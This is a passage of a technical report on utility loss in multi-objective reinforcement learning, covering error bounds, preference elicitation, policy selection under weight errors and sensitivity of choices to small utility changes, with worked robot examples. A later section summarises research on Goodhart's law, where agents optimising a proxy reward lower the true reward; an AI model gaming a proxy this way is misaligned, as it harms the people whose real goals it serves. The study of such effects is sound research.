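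Sriraman and Block (2026) reply in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that squared error is the wrong measure, because doubling a reward model's scores changes its squared error but not which answer scores highest. They instead measure how often the reward model and the true reward rank two typical answers differently. If this is rare, picking the highest-scoring answer from a well-chosen number of candidates is optimal for win rate, which is how often the selected answer beats one drawn from the language model.

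However, Sriraman and Block show that rare disagreements do not guarantee a small loss in expected reward. A disagreement counts the same whether the two answers are almost equally good or far apart in quality, but the loss depends on the size of that difference. An operator therefore cannot use the share of comparisons that û predicts correctly to bound the lost utility.

Optimisation makes the problem worse by producing policies unlike those in the test. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) relates the loss to a prediction error weighted towards the outputs the optimised policy favours. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that a reward model fitted to one policy's outputs gives inconsistent estimates once training has shifted the policy away from those outputs. Retraining the reward model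 at intervals, with extra weight on examples typical of the current policy, improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. An operator who adds policies to the offered set likewise needs to check û on the new ones.

### Rescaling the elicited utility

Multiplying û by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change which policy ranks highest. The operator can therefore replace û by cû + k, with any c above zero and any k, before calculating the utility error. The Lipschitz constant changes to cL, so the bound becomes

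loss ≤ ε + 2δ′ + 2cLη

where δ′ is the largest difference between u and cû + k on the offered policies. The best choice of c and k makes the whole sum as small as possible.

Suppose a robot user's true utilities are 5 for A, 5.5 for B and 5 for C, while û gives 13, 14 and 13. The raw utility error is 8.5, which would allow a loss of up to 17. Halving û and subtracting 1.5 reproduces the true utilities, so δ′ is zero.

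Rescaling also helps when û ranks the policies in the wrong order. In the example with weights 0.48 and 0.52, multiplying û by a number close to zero and adding 5 gives both A and C a utility of almost 5, which is within about 0.2 of their true utilities, 4.8 and 5.2. The bound falls from 1.3 to just above 0.9, or to just above the actual loss of 0.68 if the operator also knows that the gap at the true weight is 0.28. The same rescaling works for any offered set, so the loss never exceeds ε plus the difference between the best and worst true utilities in the set, however bad û is.

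*STARC* applies a similar correction to whole reward functions. It removes differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, divides out the scale, and then measures the distance. The paper proves that the loss from preferring one policy to another under the wrong reward function is at most a constant times this distance times the range of true utilities. It also proves a lower bound of the same form on the worst-case loss, so the worst-case loss is small if and only if the distance is small. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random tasks, one version of the distance correlated with the loss at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC, an earlier measure.

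*STARC* also points out that two reward functions can be very close and still rank all policies in opposite orders, if both are almost zero everywhere. This does not contradict the additive bound, because when u and û are both nearly constant, even the worst choice loses very little in the units of u. To judge whether a loss of 0.1 is small, the operator still has to compare it with the range of u across the available policies.

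### When the errors are percentages

Some guarantees limit the share of utility lost instead of the amount. If all utilities are positive, suppose that the best possible policy is worth at most 1 + ε times the best offered one. Suppose also that u and û differ by a factor of at most 1 + δ on every offered policy, and that the listed values are exact. The proof then uses the same steps, with multiplication in place of addition:

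u(v*) ≤ (1 + ε) · u(v(b))
≤ (1 + ε)(1 + δ) · û(v(b))
≤ (1 + ε)(1 + δ) · û(v(π̂))
≤ (1 + ε)(1 + δ)² · u(v(π̂))

The user therefore keeps at least 1/((1 + ε)(1 + δ)²) of the best achievable utility. If ε and δ are both 10%, the user keeps at least 75%, and the best policy may be worth up to 1.331 times the selected one, slightly more than the sum 1 + ε + 2δ = 1.3. If wrong listed values can also change û by a factor of up to 1 + κ, the denominator gains a factor of (1 + κ)².

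This bound is exact in the same way as the additive one. Two offered policies worth (1 + δ)² and 1 can both have a value of 1 + δ under û, while learning misses a policy worth (1 + ε)(1 + δ)². The operator may still multiply û by a positive constant, but may not add a constant, because that would shift the zero point used to calculate the percentages.

For the robot with {A, C}, the best policy at any weight is worth at most 10% more than the best one offered. With a true weight of 0.48 and an estimate of 0.52, u and û differ by a factor of 1.083 on both policies. The user is therefore guaranteed at least 77% of the best achievable utility, and actually gets 88%.

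In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare the overall results of heart transplant policies, such as deaths on the waiting list and fairness, and combined the answers into one linear utility, û. Under û, their optimised policy achieved 95% of what perfect foresight would have allowed, while the current US policy achieved 66%. The share under the true utility u could be lower. If û were within a factor of 1.1 of u for every policy, including the one with perfect foresight, the guaranteed share under u would be 0.95/1.1², or about 79%.

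### What an operator can measure

The Lipschitz constant L is the easiest quantity to obtain because it depends only on û, which the operator has written down or fitted. It is 1 for a weighted sum and the larger of the two weights for the robot's Chebyshev utility. An elicited utility that jumps at a threshold has no Lipschitz constant, so the bound doesn't limit the loss if there is any value error.

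Data from new episodes can be used to bound η at a chosen confidence level, as long as the test environment matches the one where the policy will run. If the bound on η holds with 95% confidence, so does the bound on the loss, assuming the other terms are certain.

A certificate from optimistic linear support or IPRO can limit ε if the solver is reliable and the true utility belongs to the family that the certificate covers. Converting Röpke and colleagues' distance into a limit on ε requires a Lipschitz constant of u, which the operator cannot calculate from û. This constant is separate from the L in the last term of the bound.

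In some tasks, theory can bound the combined loss from missing policies and wrong values. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) studies how much data a learner must collect from a simulator to find a nearly optimal policy for every weighted sum of the objectives. The learner collects one dataset and then handles any weights without further simulation. Such a guarantee does not cover error in the utility, because it applies to the weights the learner is given, which may differ from the user's.

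The utility error δ is the hardest term to limit, because nobody can observe u directly. A linear form helps a great deal because it links the errors on different policies. For example, the change in weights that raises the estimated utility of A by 1 also raises that of B by 0.1 and lowers that of C by 1, so a linear û cannot have an error of 1 on A and no error on the other policies.

Zilberstein and colleagues use this link to derive a uniform limit from a person's answers. Part of their method keeps the set of weights consistent with those answers, and each new answer removes some of them. If no two remaining weight vectors are more than ρ apart, the estimated utility is off by at most ρ for every outcome vector of length 1. The robot's longest value vectors have length 10, so its limit is 10ρ. If the answers had narrowed the weight on speed to between 0.48 and 0.52, ρ would be 0.057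 and the certified δ would be 0.57, whereas direct calculation gives 0.4. To bring 2δ below 0.1 by direct calculation, the operator would have to know the weight to within 0.005.

The certificate is valid only if every answer agrees with the true weights up to a stated margin. An answer that is off by more than that can remove the true weights from the set, which may then shrink around the wrong weights. People's limited precision also keeps δ above zero. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, assume that a user cannot tell two policies apart when their utilities are too close, and note that no number of comparisons can then recover the exact weights. If a robot's user cannot notice utility differences of 0.1 and finds A and B equally good, the weight on speed could be anywhere from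 0.544 to 0.567. A's utility is then uncertain by about 0.11 in each direction, although choosing the worse of the two policies would lose at most 0.1.

The operator must also assume that the utility is linear. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that without some such structure, finding the best outcome for just two people can require information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. They tested the linear form by giving language models the participants' answers and written explanations, and none of the models was more accurate than the linear utility. This supports the view that the linear form describes most answers well, but the test measures average accuracy, and δ depends on the offered policy that the linear form describes worst.

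## When the errors aggravate or cancel each other

Although the bound on the combined loss has a separate term for each error, the loss itself may be larger or smaller than the sum of the losses each error would cause alone. Correcting only one error can increase the loss. Calculations in this section without a cited source are original to this report.

### Taking the loss of 0.68 apart

In the earlier example, the robot's offered set lacks B, the true weight on speed is 0.48, and the system estimates it at 0.52. The user loses 0.68. The table shows the selected policy and the loss when the operator corrects either error or both:

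| Estimated weight | Offered set {A, C} | Offered set {A, B, C} |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 (correct) | C, loss 0.28 | B, loss 0 |
| 0.52 | A, loss 0.68 | B, loss 0 |

The missing policy alone lowers utility by 0.28, and the wrong weight alone doesn't lower it at all. Together, the two errors lower it by 0.68. The additional 0.40 is the difference between the utilities of C and A at the true weight, 5.20 − 4.80.

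If B were in the set, the weight error would have caused no loss, because the system selects B for any estimate from 5/11 to 5/9, including both 0.48 and 0.52. Without B, A and C tie at 0.5, so an estimate on the wrong side of 0.5 makes the system choose the policy at the opposite end of the front. For the same weight error, choosing wrongly between A and C also loses more than twice as much utility as choosing wrongly between A and B.

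An operator who tested the weight error on the complete set would find that it had no effect, and might wrongly conclude that the estimate was good enough for {A, C} too. With {A, C}, correcting the weight reduces the utility loss by 0.40, and adding B removes the entire loss of 0.68.

Two errors can also together cause a loss that neither would cause alone. Suppose all three policies are available, the true weight is 0.5, and the list gives A's speed as 10.8 instead of 10. At the correct weight, A appears to be worth 5.4 and B 5.5, so the system still selects B. It also selects B if the values are correct but the weight is estimated as 0.52. With both errors, A appears to be worth 5.62 and B 5.52, so the system selects A and the user loses 0.5 in utility.

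### The cross term on a smooth front

On the quarter-circle front, where speed² + safety² = 100, the loss has no sudden steps, but the errors still interact. Weights and policies can both be described by their angle from the speed axis. If the selected policy is at an angle θ from the user's weights, the user loses a fraction 1 − cos θ of the best achievable utility.

Suppose the offered set has ten policies, spaced every 10° from 0° to 90°. No user's direction is more than 5° from the nearest policy, so with correct weights the loss is at most 0.38%. If the whole front is available but the estimated weights are 10° off, the loss is 1.52%. With both errors, the selected policy can be 15° from the user's direction, and the loss can reach 3.41%, more than the 1.90% sum of the two separate losses.

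All three losses can be compared for one user whose true weights are at 35° (a weight on speed of about 0.59) but are estimated at 45° (a weight of 0.5). With the correct weights and ten policies, the system selects the policy at 30° or 40°, and the user loses 0.38%. With the wrong weights and the full front, it selects the policy at 45°, and the user loses 1.52%. With the wrong weights and ten policies, the policies at 40° and 50° tie, and the user loses 3.41% if the system picks the one at 50°.

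For a distance α to the nearest policy and a weight error β in the same direction, the formula for the cosine of a sum gives

1 − cos(α + β) = (1 − cos α) + (1 − cos β) + [sin α · sin β − (1 − cos α)(1 − cos β)]

The first two terms are the losses from each error alone. The bracket is the cross term, which is close to αβ for small angles in radians. Here it is 1.51%, about as large as the loss from the weight error alone. It arises because the loss grows roughly with the square of the total angle, so a 5° displacement adds much more loss when the selection is already 10° off.

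If the system breaks the tie the other way and picks the policy at 40°, the user loses only 0.38%. The same wrong weights lose 1.52% on the full front. The loss is smaller here because the policy at 40° happens to lie closer to the user's true optimum than the one those weights would pick on the full front. The two displacements now have opposite signs, and the cross term is about −1.52%.

Suppose the estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between two policies, whatever the direction of the weight error. Away from the ends of the front, the average loss is then 1.64%, almost exactly the sum of the average losses from the limited set alone (0.13%) and the weight error alone (1.52%). An operator who serves many users can therefore add the average losses if the two errors are unrelated, but an operator who must protect every user cannot add the maximum losses in this way.

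### More policies or better weights

To reduce the maximum loss of 3.41%, the operator can train more policies or ask the user more questions:

| Offered set | Weight error | Largest angle | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 policies | 10° | 15° | 3.41% |
| 19 policies | 10° | 12.5° | 2.37% |
| Full front | 10° | 10° | 1.52% |
| 10 policies | 5° | 10° | 1.52% |

Nearly doubling the number of policies halves the spacing between them but reduces the largest angle by only 2.5°. Halving the weight error reduces it by 5°, as much as an unlimited number of policies would. To bring the loss below 1%, the largest angle must be at most about 8.1°. No set can achieve this with a weight error of 10°, but sixteen policies are enough with an error of 5°.

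When the weight error is small, adding policies can reduce the loss more than improving the weights. With a weight error of 2° and ten policies, the loss is at most 0.75%. Halving the weight error lowers this bound to 0.55%, while using 19 policies lowers it to 0.31%. Reducing either error by one degree lowers the bound by the same amount, so the choice depends on how much training or how many questions that takes. Extra objectives increase the training needed, since halving the spacing on a front with three objectives takes about four times as many policies.

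### When a correction makes things worse

When two errors cancel, correcting only one leaves the operator worse off. Suppose the robot's true weight is 0.5, the estimate is 0.57, and the list understates A's speed as 9.5. The estimated utilities are then 5.42 for A and 5.57 for B, so the system correctly selects B. If the operator re-tests the policies and corrects the list, A's estimated utility rises to 5.70, so the system selects A and the user loses 0.5 in utility.

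Adding a policy can do the same kind of harm. Suppose the true weight is 0.5, the estimate is 0.6, and the learned set contains only B and C. B has an estimated utility of 5.6 and C of 4, so the system selects B and the user loses nothing. Adding A completes the set and reduces its largest coverage gap over all linear utilities from 4, at a weight of 1, to zero. But A has an estimated utility of 6, so the system selects it, and the user's loss rises to 0.5.

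Adding policy A harms the user because the weight error overstates A's utility by 1 and B's by only 0.1, so the system now wrongly chooses A. In general, a new policy makes a user worse off if the system selects it and its true utility is lower than that of the previous choice. The coverage gap does not measure either condition, because its definition assumes that the user picks correctly.

This doesn't mean that operators should withhold policies. If the estimated weight is the average of all the weights the user might have, given the evidence, then a policy's estimated linear utility equals its average true utility. The system selects the policy with the highest average, and adding policies can't lower that maximum. Suppose the estimate of 0.6 reflects equal chances that the true weight is 0.5 or 0.7. Choosing A over B loses 0.5 in the first case and gains 1.3 in the second, so adding A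 gains 0.4 on average.

The argument fails when the estimates are systematically wrong. If the system always overstates the weight on speed by 0.1, every user with a true weight between 0.456 and 0.555 gets A instead of B once A is available. The argument also requires utility to be linear in the weights, which a Chebyshev utility is not.

### Policies assembled on request

So far, the system has picked one policy from the list and run it unchanged. Generalized policy improvement (GPI), which GPI linear support uses to decide where to train, can also serve a user with new weights and might do better than any policy on the list.

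For each stored policy, the agent keeps a vector of action values, q(s, a). This is the expected discounted reward on each objective if the agent takes action a in state s and follows that policy from then on. Given requested weights w, the agent chooses

action in state s = argmax over a of max{ w·qᵢ(s, a) : i = 1, …, n }

It repeats this choice in every state, so it may switch between stored policies during a run. A delivery robot could follow its fast policy along an empty corridor and its slow one past a crowd.

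The combination is guaranteed to be at least as good as every stored policy only at the requested weights. Suppose the robot stores A and C, its true weight is 0.48, and the system requests a policy for 0.52. The guarantee then requires a utility of at least 5.20 under the estimated weights, and both A and B meet it. If the combined behaviour is B, the user loses nothing. If it is A, the user receives 4.80, which is less than the 5.20 that C would have given, even though C was part of the combination.

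In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) tested GPI in a simulated room seen from a first-person view. The combined policies did as well as an agent that also learned a new policy for the task when all rewards were positive, but that agent eventually did better on tasks with negative rewards. GPI can therefore reduce a coverage gap without further training, but it doesn't always close it.

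#### The bound and its missing term

The bound for unfinished runs, 2(rd + e)/(1 − γ), is Theorem 3.6 of Alegre and colleagues, who adapted it from *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016). As before, r is the largest one-step reward, d is the distance to the nearest trained weights, and e is the largest training shortfall.

The theorem assumes exact action values and measures the loss under the requested weights. If the true weights lie at a distance h from them, the user's reward at each step differs from the requested one by at most rh. Over a whole run, the difference in total reward is at most

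rh + γrh + γ²rh + … = rh / (1 − γ)

Like the term in d, this difference counts twice:

loss ≤ 2(rh + rd + e) / (1 − γ)

Barreto and colleagues proved that a bound with the same extra term holds for any two reward functions, linear or not. In their bound, e is instead the largest error in the stored action values.

With γ = 0.99, the factor 2/(1 − γ) is 200, and its effect on the bound depends on how the rewards arrive. If the robot earns its reward in small amounts, with no one-step vector longer than r = 0.1, its total can be no longer than 10, as in the example. For a true weight of 0.48 and a request of 0.52, h is 0.057, and the wrong request adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.057 ≈ 1.13 to the bound. If the robot earned everything in one reward at the end of a short trip, r would be at least 10 and the same error would add at least 113, although no policy is worth more than 10.

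The distance to the trained weights can matter even more. If the robot has trained only for speed alone and for safety alone, the nearest trained weights are 0.68 away from the request. With small regular rewards, this distance adds 13.6, bringing the total to 14.7, although the user in this example can lose no more than 0.68.

The earlier bound of 1.12, which uses the gap under the estimated weights, is much tighter because it avoids the discount factor. It still holds here, since the combined policy is at least as good as A and C under those weights and its utility error, like theirs, is at most 0.4.

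In practice, GPI can do far better than the theorem guarantees. Alegre and colleagues also used γ = 0.99 on Deep Sea Treasure, where both the GPI combination and the best stored policy had near-zero loss. But they gave the agent the correct weights in each test, so the experiment doesn't test the term in h.

Two recent papers extend the method. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) allows the environment to differ between training and use, as when a robot trained on dry floors is used on wet ones. Its bound adds terms that grow with the difference in transition probabilities and are zero when the environments match. In a grid-based test with new combinations of rewards and dynamics, its method reached a policy accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 86.7% for an earlier method that adapts only to new rewards.

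The other paper, *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025), addresses the number of policies in a convex coverage set, which often grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues train a second policy that gives GPI different weights in different states. They prove that a set of base policies no larger than the convex coverage set can then produce an optimal policy for every linear utility. This removes the coverage gap with less training, but the system still optimises for the weights it receives, so on the quarter circle a user whose weights are 10° off would still lose 1.52%.

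### When the learned objectives are wrong

The average on the quarter circle was harmless because the missing policies and the weight error were unrelated. They can also share a cause, for example when a system has to learn the objectives themselves from people's judgments.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi et al., 2026) studies a setting in which an expert compares two runs of a task. The expert can prefer either run, call them equally good, or call them incomparable because each is better in some respect. The system infers a reward for each objective from these answers, then uses standard multi-objective methods to find policies.

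In their model, an expert is more likely to answer "incomparable" as the objectives disagree more, and how quickly this likelihood rises depends on the expert's sensitivity to conflict. That sensitivity cannot be estimated from the answers, because an expert who is very sensitive to small conflicts responds just like one who is less sensitive to large ones. Drago and colleagues therefore fix the sensitivity in advance, preferably at or above its true level. If c is the true sensitivity divided by the assumed one, the learned objectives have the correct average, but the differences between them are multiplied by c.

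With two objectives, every policy that is best for some weighting of the learned objectives is also best for some weighting of the true ones. But the search covers only part of the true weight range. A weight a on a learned objective corresponds to a true weight of

0.5 + c(a − 0.5)

If c is 0.5, searching from 0 to 1 covers only true weights from 0.25 to 0.75. The robot would still find A, B and C, because both of its inner corner weights lie in that range. On the quarter circle, a user who cares only about speed would lose 5.1% of their utility.

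The robot starts to lose policies when the assumed sensitivity is much too high. The table shows what happens at 12.5 times the true level, where c is 0.08:

| Policy | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | (5.40, 4.60) |
| B | (6, 5) | (5.54, 5.46) |
| C | (0, 10) | (4.60, 5.40) |

B now appears to beat A and C on both objectives, so the learned front contains only B. B is Pareto-optimal under the true objectives, and a coverage test on the learned objectives would show a gap of zero. But a user whose true weight on speed is 0.8 gets 5.8 from B instead of 8 from A, a loss of 2.2.

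Correcting either error alone would not help this user. If the operator added A to the set, the system would still apply the weight of 0.8 to the learned values and select B, by 5.52 to 5.24. If the operator corrected the values but not the set, B would still be the only policy available. The loss is 2.2 whether one error is present or both. In the first example, by contrast, the wrong weight did harm only when B was missing.

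With three objectives, the comparisons leave more room for error because the learned objectives may also be rotated mixtures of the true ones. Some weightings of the learned objectives then put negative weight on a true one. Drago and colleagues show that if c is 1, another policy might beat a recovered one on all three objectives, but not by more than a quarter of the largest objective's range on all three at once. They also show that if c is 0.5 or less, no policy can beat a recovered one on all three. A high assumed sensitivity therefore protects the quality of the recovered policies but reduces their coverage. For more than three objectives, Drago and colleagues say their identifiability guarantees become vacuous.

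These results also assume that the learned model reproduces the expert's answers perfectly. Fitting the model can stop at a local optimum, and the bound on the resulting error includes a term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and does not shrink with more data.

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves the stronger result that a system can recover an entire convex front if its teacher receives a set of weights before each comparison and always answers correctly under them. But such a teacher must be able to apply any set of weights, which is much harder than saying which of two runs is better.

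### Training only near an early estimate

A system can also cause both errors by asking the user about their preferences too early. If it then concentrates its training on the policies the user seems to want, a wrong early estimate determines both which policies it learns and which one it selects.

The narrow set may appear to add no loss while the estimate stays the same. Suppose a system on the quarter circle starts with an estimate that is 30° off and trains only for directions within 10° of that estimate. The user loses 13.4%, the same as with the full front, because the system would select the same policy from either. If the user's later answers correct the estimate, the loss would fall to zero with the full front but only to 6.0% with the narrow set, because its nearest policy is still 20° away from the user's true direction.

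The master's thesis *Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Zeng, 2025) tested a method of this kind. The method trains a population of policies and asks the user to pick a favourite after each round. A policy is then eligible for further training only if it scores at least z − k√|z| on every objective, where z is the favourite's score on that objective and k sets how far below it a policy may fall.

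Zeng compared this method with an ordinary one that searches the whole front. A simulated user always picked the policy closest to a target value vector, and the test measured whether the method found a policy that met the target within a fixed number of steps. One task was to drive a car out of a valley, trading time against fuel, and the other was to make a simulated robot run, trading speed against effort. The table shows how many of five runs failed:

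| Task and target | Guided by the user | Whole front |
|---|---|---|
| Car, balanced | 0 | 0 |
| Car, fast | 0 | 5 |
| Car, low fuel | 0 | 2 |
| Runner, balanced | 2 | 0 |
| Runner, fast | 4 | 1 |
| Runner, low effort | 0 | 4 |

Guidance helped with three of the four targets that favoured one objective, but it did worse on two of the runner's targets. Zeng attributes those failures to local optima. The simulated user kept choosing the same policy, and the bounds excluded the intermediate policies that might have led to a better one. In a related test on the runner, the bounds once excluded every policy and left the population empty. The failure rates are rough estimates because each target had only five runs. The simulated user never made a mistake, so real users would add a further risk.

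Even a correct answer can exclude the best policy if the user gives it before learning has found that policy. Suppose the robot's user has a true weight of 0.52 and the first round has produced only A and C. The user correctly picks A, which is worth 5.2 against C's 4.8. Zeng's rule then sets a minimum speed of 10 − k√10. Unless k is at least about 1.27, this excludes B, whose speed is 6, and the user loses 0.32 in utility. Asking more questions about the remaining policies would not reveal the problem, because B is not among them.

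Zeng suggests relaxing the bounds when progress stalls. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), Chen, Truong and colleagues search outside the bounds as a regular part of the method. One of their applications is internal radiotherapy for cervical cancer. A clinician might want the radiation to cover more than 95% of the tumour but accept 90%, and might want the bladder to receive less than 513 centigrays but allow up to 601.

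Their system treats these figures as noisy evidence of what the clinician wants and concentrates on treatment plans that fit them. After seeing some plans, the clinician can move a bound, and the system updates its estimate. A separate component checks how the best plan would change if the bounds moved, and searches outside them for better plans the clinician may have overlooked. For the robot user who picked A, a search below the minimum speed could bring B back into consideration.

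## When a small error selects a distant policy

Suppose the robot's offered set contains only A, worth (10, 0), and C, worth (0, 10), and the user's true weight on speed is 0.495. C is then worth 5.05 to the user and A is worth 4.95. If the system estimates the weight at 0.505, it selects A. This error of 0.01 moves the choice from one end of the front to the other, but it reduces the user's utility by only 0.1, in addition to the 0.445 already lost because B is missing.

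A change of policy like this, caused by a small change in the elicited utility, is a flip. The cost of a flip shrinks with the error in the weights, but the length of the jump does not. With a true weight of 0.4999 and an estimate of 0.5001, the cost falls to 0.002 and the robot still drives flat out instead of very slowly. (The robot calculations in this section and the margin test are original to this report.)

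Botros and colleagues prove that the best achievable utility changes continuously with the weights, even where the best solution does not. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves a similar pair of results for reward functions in general. If no reward changes by more than ε, the value of acting optimally changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), but the optimal policy can change abruptly.

Xu's proof starts from a reward function under which two actions tie for best in some state. It raises the value of one action by ε and works backwards to a reward function that produces the new values. This function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, but it makes the favoured action the only optimal one, however small ε is. Breaking ties at random doesn't prevent this jump, because the policy would go from choosing evenly between the two actions to always taking one of them.

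### Straight stretches and corners

The shape of the front determines how far an error in the weights moves the choice. On a smooth front with two objectives, the system selects the point where the slope of the front matches the ratio of the weights. Where the front is nearly straight, its slope hardly changes over a long distance, so a small change in the weights moves the choice a long way. At a sharp corner the slope changes all at once, so the system selects the same point for a wide range of weights.

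*A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) uses this relation to explain why evenly spaced weights often don't produce evenly spread solutions. The weights correspond to slopes on the Pareto front, so evenly spread solutions may need very uneven weights.

McClelland's fronts, xᵏ + yᵏ = 1, show how large the effect can be. The table gives the selected point when the weight on x rises from 0.50 to 0.55:

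| Front | Selected at 0.50 | Selected at 0.55 | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly straight (k = 1.1) | (0.53, 0.53) | (0.91, 0.12) | 0.56 |
| Quarter circle (k = 2) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.77, 0.63) | 0.10 |
| Nearly square (k = 8) | (0.92, 0.92) | (0.93, 0.90) | 0.02 |

With a finite set of policies, the choice changes only when the weight crosses a corner weight. In the set {A, C}, the only jump is at 0.5, with length 14.1. Adding B replaces it with two shorter jumps, of 7.8 at 5/11 and 6.4 at 5/9, so changing the weight from 0.495 to 0.505 no longer changes the choice.

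The farther a middle policy lies beyond the line between its neighbours, the less sensitive the choice is to small errors in the weight. If B were worth only (5.1, 5.1), it would be best between 0.49 and 0.51, and moving the weight from 0.485 to 0.515 would still take the robot from C to A. If B were worth (8, 8), it would be best from 0.2 to 0.8. The jumps at the ends of that range would be 8.2 long, slightly longer than with the original B, so moving B farther from the line makes jumps rarer but not shorter.

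### How much weight error the choice can absorb

An operator can check how close the system is to a flip without knowing the true weights. The margin is the lead of the selected policy over the runner-up under the elicited utility. For each rival π, the lead under the estimated weights is

m(π) = ŵ·(v(π̂) − v(π))

Under the true weights w, the lead changes by (w − ŵ)·(v(π̂) − v(π)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is no larger than the length of w − ŵ times the distance between the two value vectors. The system therefore selects the same policy under the true weights if

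‖w − ŵ‖ < m(π) / ‖v(π̂) − v(π)‖, for every rival π in S

With two objectives, the calculation is simpler. A's lead over C changes by 20 for each unit of weight moved from safety to speed, so a lead of 0.1 disappears after a change of 0.005. The leads between A and B change at a rate of 9, and those between B and C at a rate of 11:

| Offered set | Estimated weight | Selected | Margin | Weight error tolerated |
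|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, C} | 0.505 | A | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| {A, B, C} | 0.505 | B | 0.455 | 0.050 |
| {A, B, C} | 0.56 | A | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| {A, B, C} | 0.80 | A | 2.20 | 0.244 |

The margin alone can be misleading. Suppose the set also contains a near-copy of A, worth (9.9, 0.05), and the estimated weight is 0.7. A leads the copy by only 0.055 and B by 1.3, but B would overtake A first as the weight fell. B would overtake after a fall of 0.144, while the copy is so similar to A that it would overtake only after a fall of 0.37. The operator has to divide A's lead over each rival by the distance to that rival and use the smallest result.

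Errors in the listed values reduce how much of a lead the operator can rely on. If each score may be off by η, the operator should first subtract 2η from every lead. With η at 0.25, this subtracts 0.5, so B's margin of 0.455 would no longer guarantee anything.

No test can give a positive tolerance at weights where policies tie. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the best policy at any weights stays best within some small box around them, so a finite grid can represent all weights. This is false at a corner weight, since any box around it contains weights that favour different policies. For a finite front the harm is limited, because a fine enough grid still includes a weight for every policy that is best over some range of weights.

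### Distance in values and distance in behaviour

Two policies can have almost the same value vector and behave very differently. If the robot can pass a pillar on the left or the right with nearly equal speed and safety, switching routes barely changes the value vector, but anyone standing beside the pillar would notice the switch.

The occupancy measure describes behaviour more directly. It measures how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The value vector is the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies. Policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same value vector, but the converse does not always hold.

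On a complete front, neighbouring policies prescribe similar actions. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, study tasks with finitely many states and actions, where a run can start in any state and policies may choose actions at random. They prove that the corners of the front are deterministic policies and that neighbouring corners almost always differ in their action in only one state. Exceptions have probability zero if the task's rewards and transition probabilities are drawn at random, but a task designed with exact symmetries could be an exception.

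If learning has missed the policies in between, a small error in the utility can switch the selection to a policy that acts differently in many states. Li and colleagues' theorem also suggests how to find the missing policies. In a task with 20 states and 4 actions, only 60 of the 1.1 trillion deterministic policies differ from a given one in a single state. Their algorithm solves the task for one set of weights, then moves along the front by checking these neighbours. It needs an exact model of the task, which a reinforcement learning system usually lacks.

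Two policies that differ in only one state can still have occupancy measures that are far apart. If the robot chooses between a corridor and a ramp at the start of each trip, changing that one action changes everything it does afterwards.

### Jumps when a reward function drifts

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) applied this geometry to agents trained on a proxy, an imperfect substitute for the true reward. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people target it. In reinforcement learning, the true reward may rise at first and then fall as the agent gets better at earning the proxy.

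The occupancy measures of all policies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the optimal policy is at the corner furthest in that direction. In an example with two states and two actions, Karwowski and colleagues trained policies on the true reward and on two proxies at different angles from it. Comparing the runs, they attribute the fall in true reward to the optimal policy jumping from one corner to another once the angle between the proxy and the true reward exceeds a critical value.

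To see how often the true reward falls during training, the researchers generated grid worlds, branching trees, and random tasks with up to 512 states. For each task they drew two reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended in increasing amounts of the other to produce ten proxies. They then varied how hard the agent optimised each proxy. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure measures losses during training, not flips, and it depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, but it shows that the problem also occurs outside specially constructed examples.

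Their main theorem resembles the margin test but uses occupancy measures instead of value vectors. Suppose the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. Some reward in that range reverses the ranking of two policies exactly when the better one's lead under the proxy, divided by the distance between their occupancy measures, is less than sin θ times the length of the proxy (after removing parts that cannot affect the ranking). The same formula works for the robot's weights and value vectors. B leads A at equal weights, and the two tie when the weight vector turns by 6.3°.

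Karwowski and colleagues used the theorem to stop training as soon as further progress on the proxy might lower the true reward. This kept the true reward from falling in every experiment, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of task. The method also needs a reliable upper limit on θ.

### Are flips harmless?

For a linear utility, the bound on the loss from weight error implies that a small error in the weights can make the system choose A over C only if the two policies have almost the same true utility. The user should therefore hardly mind which one runs. This assumes that the objectives include everything the user cares about, that the true utility is linear, and that the user doesn't mind the change itself.

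Suppose the user also cares about quiet, which the system does not measure. Quiet makes up 10% of the true utility, and the old weights share the other 90%. C scores 10 for quiet and A scores 0. With a true weight of 0.495 within the measured part, C is worth 5.545 and A is worth 4.455. The flip to A now loses 1.09 instead of 0.1, and a smaller weight error that still caused the flip would lose at least 1. A flip from A to C could help this user just as much, because the system ignores noise when it chooses between a loud robot and a quiet one. If the system measured quiet and gave it the right weight, A and C would tie at 0.556, and estimates of 0.495 and 0.505 would both select C.

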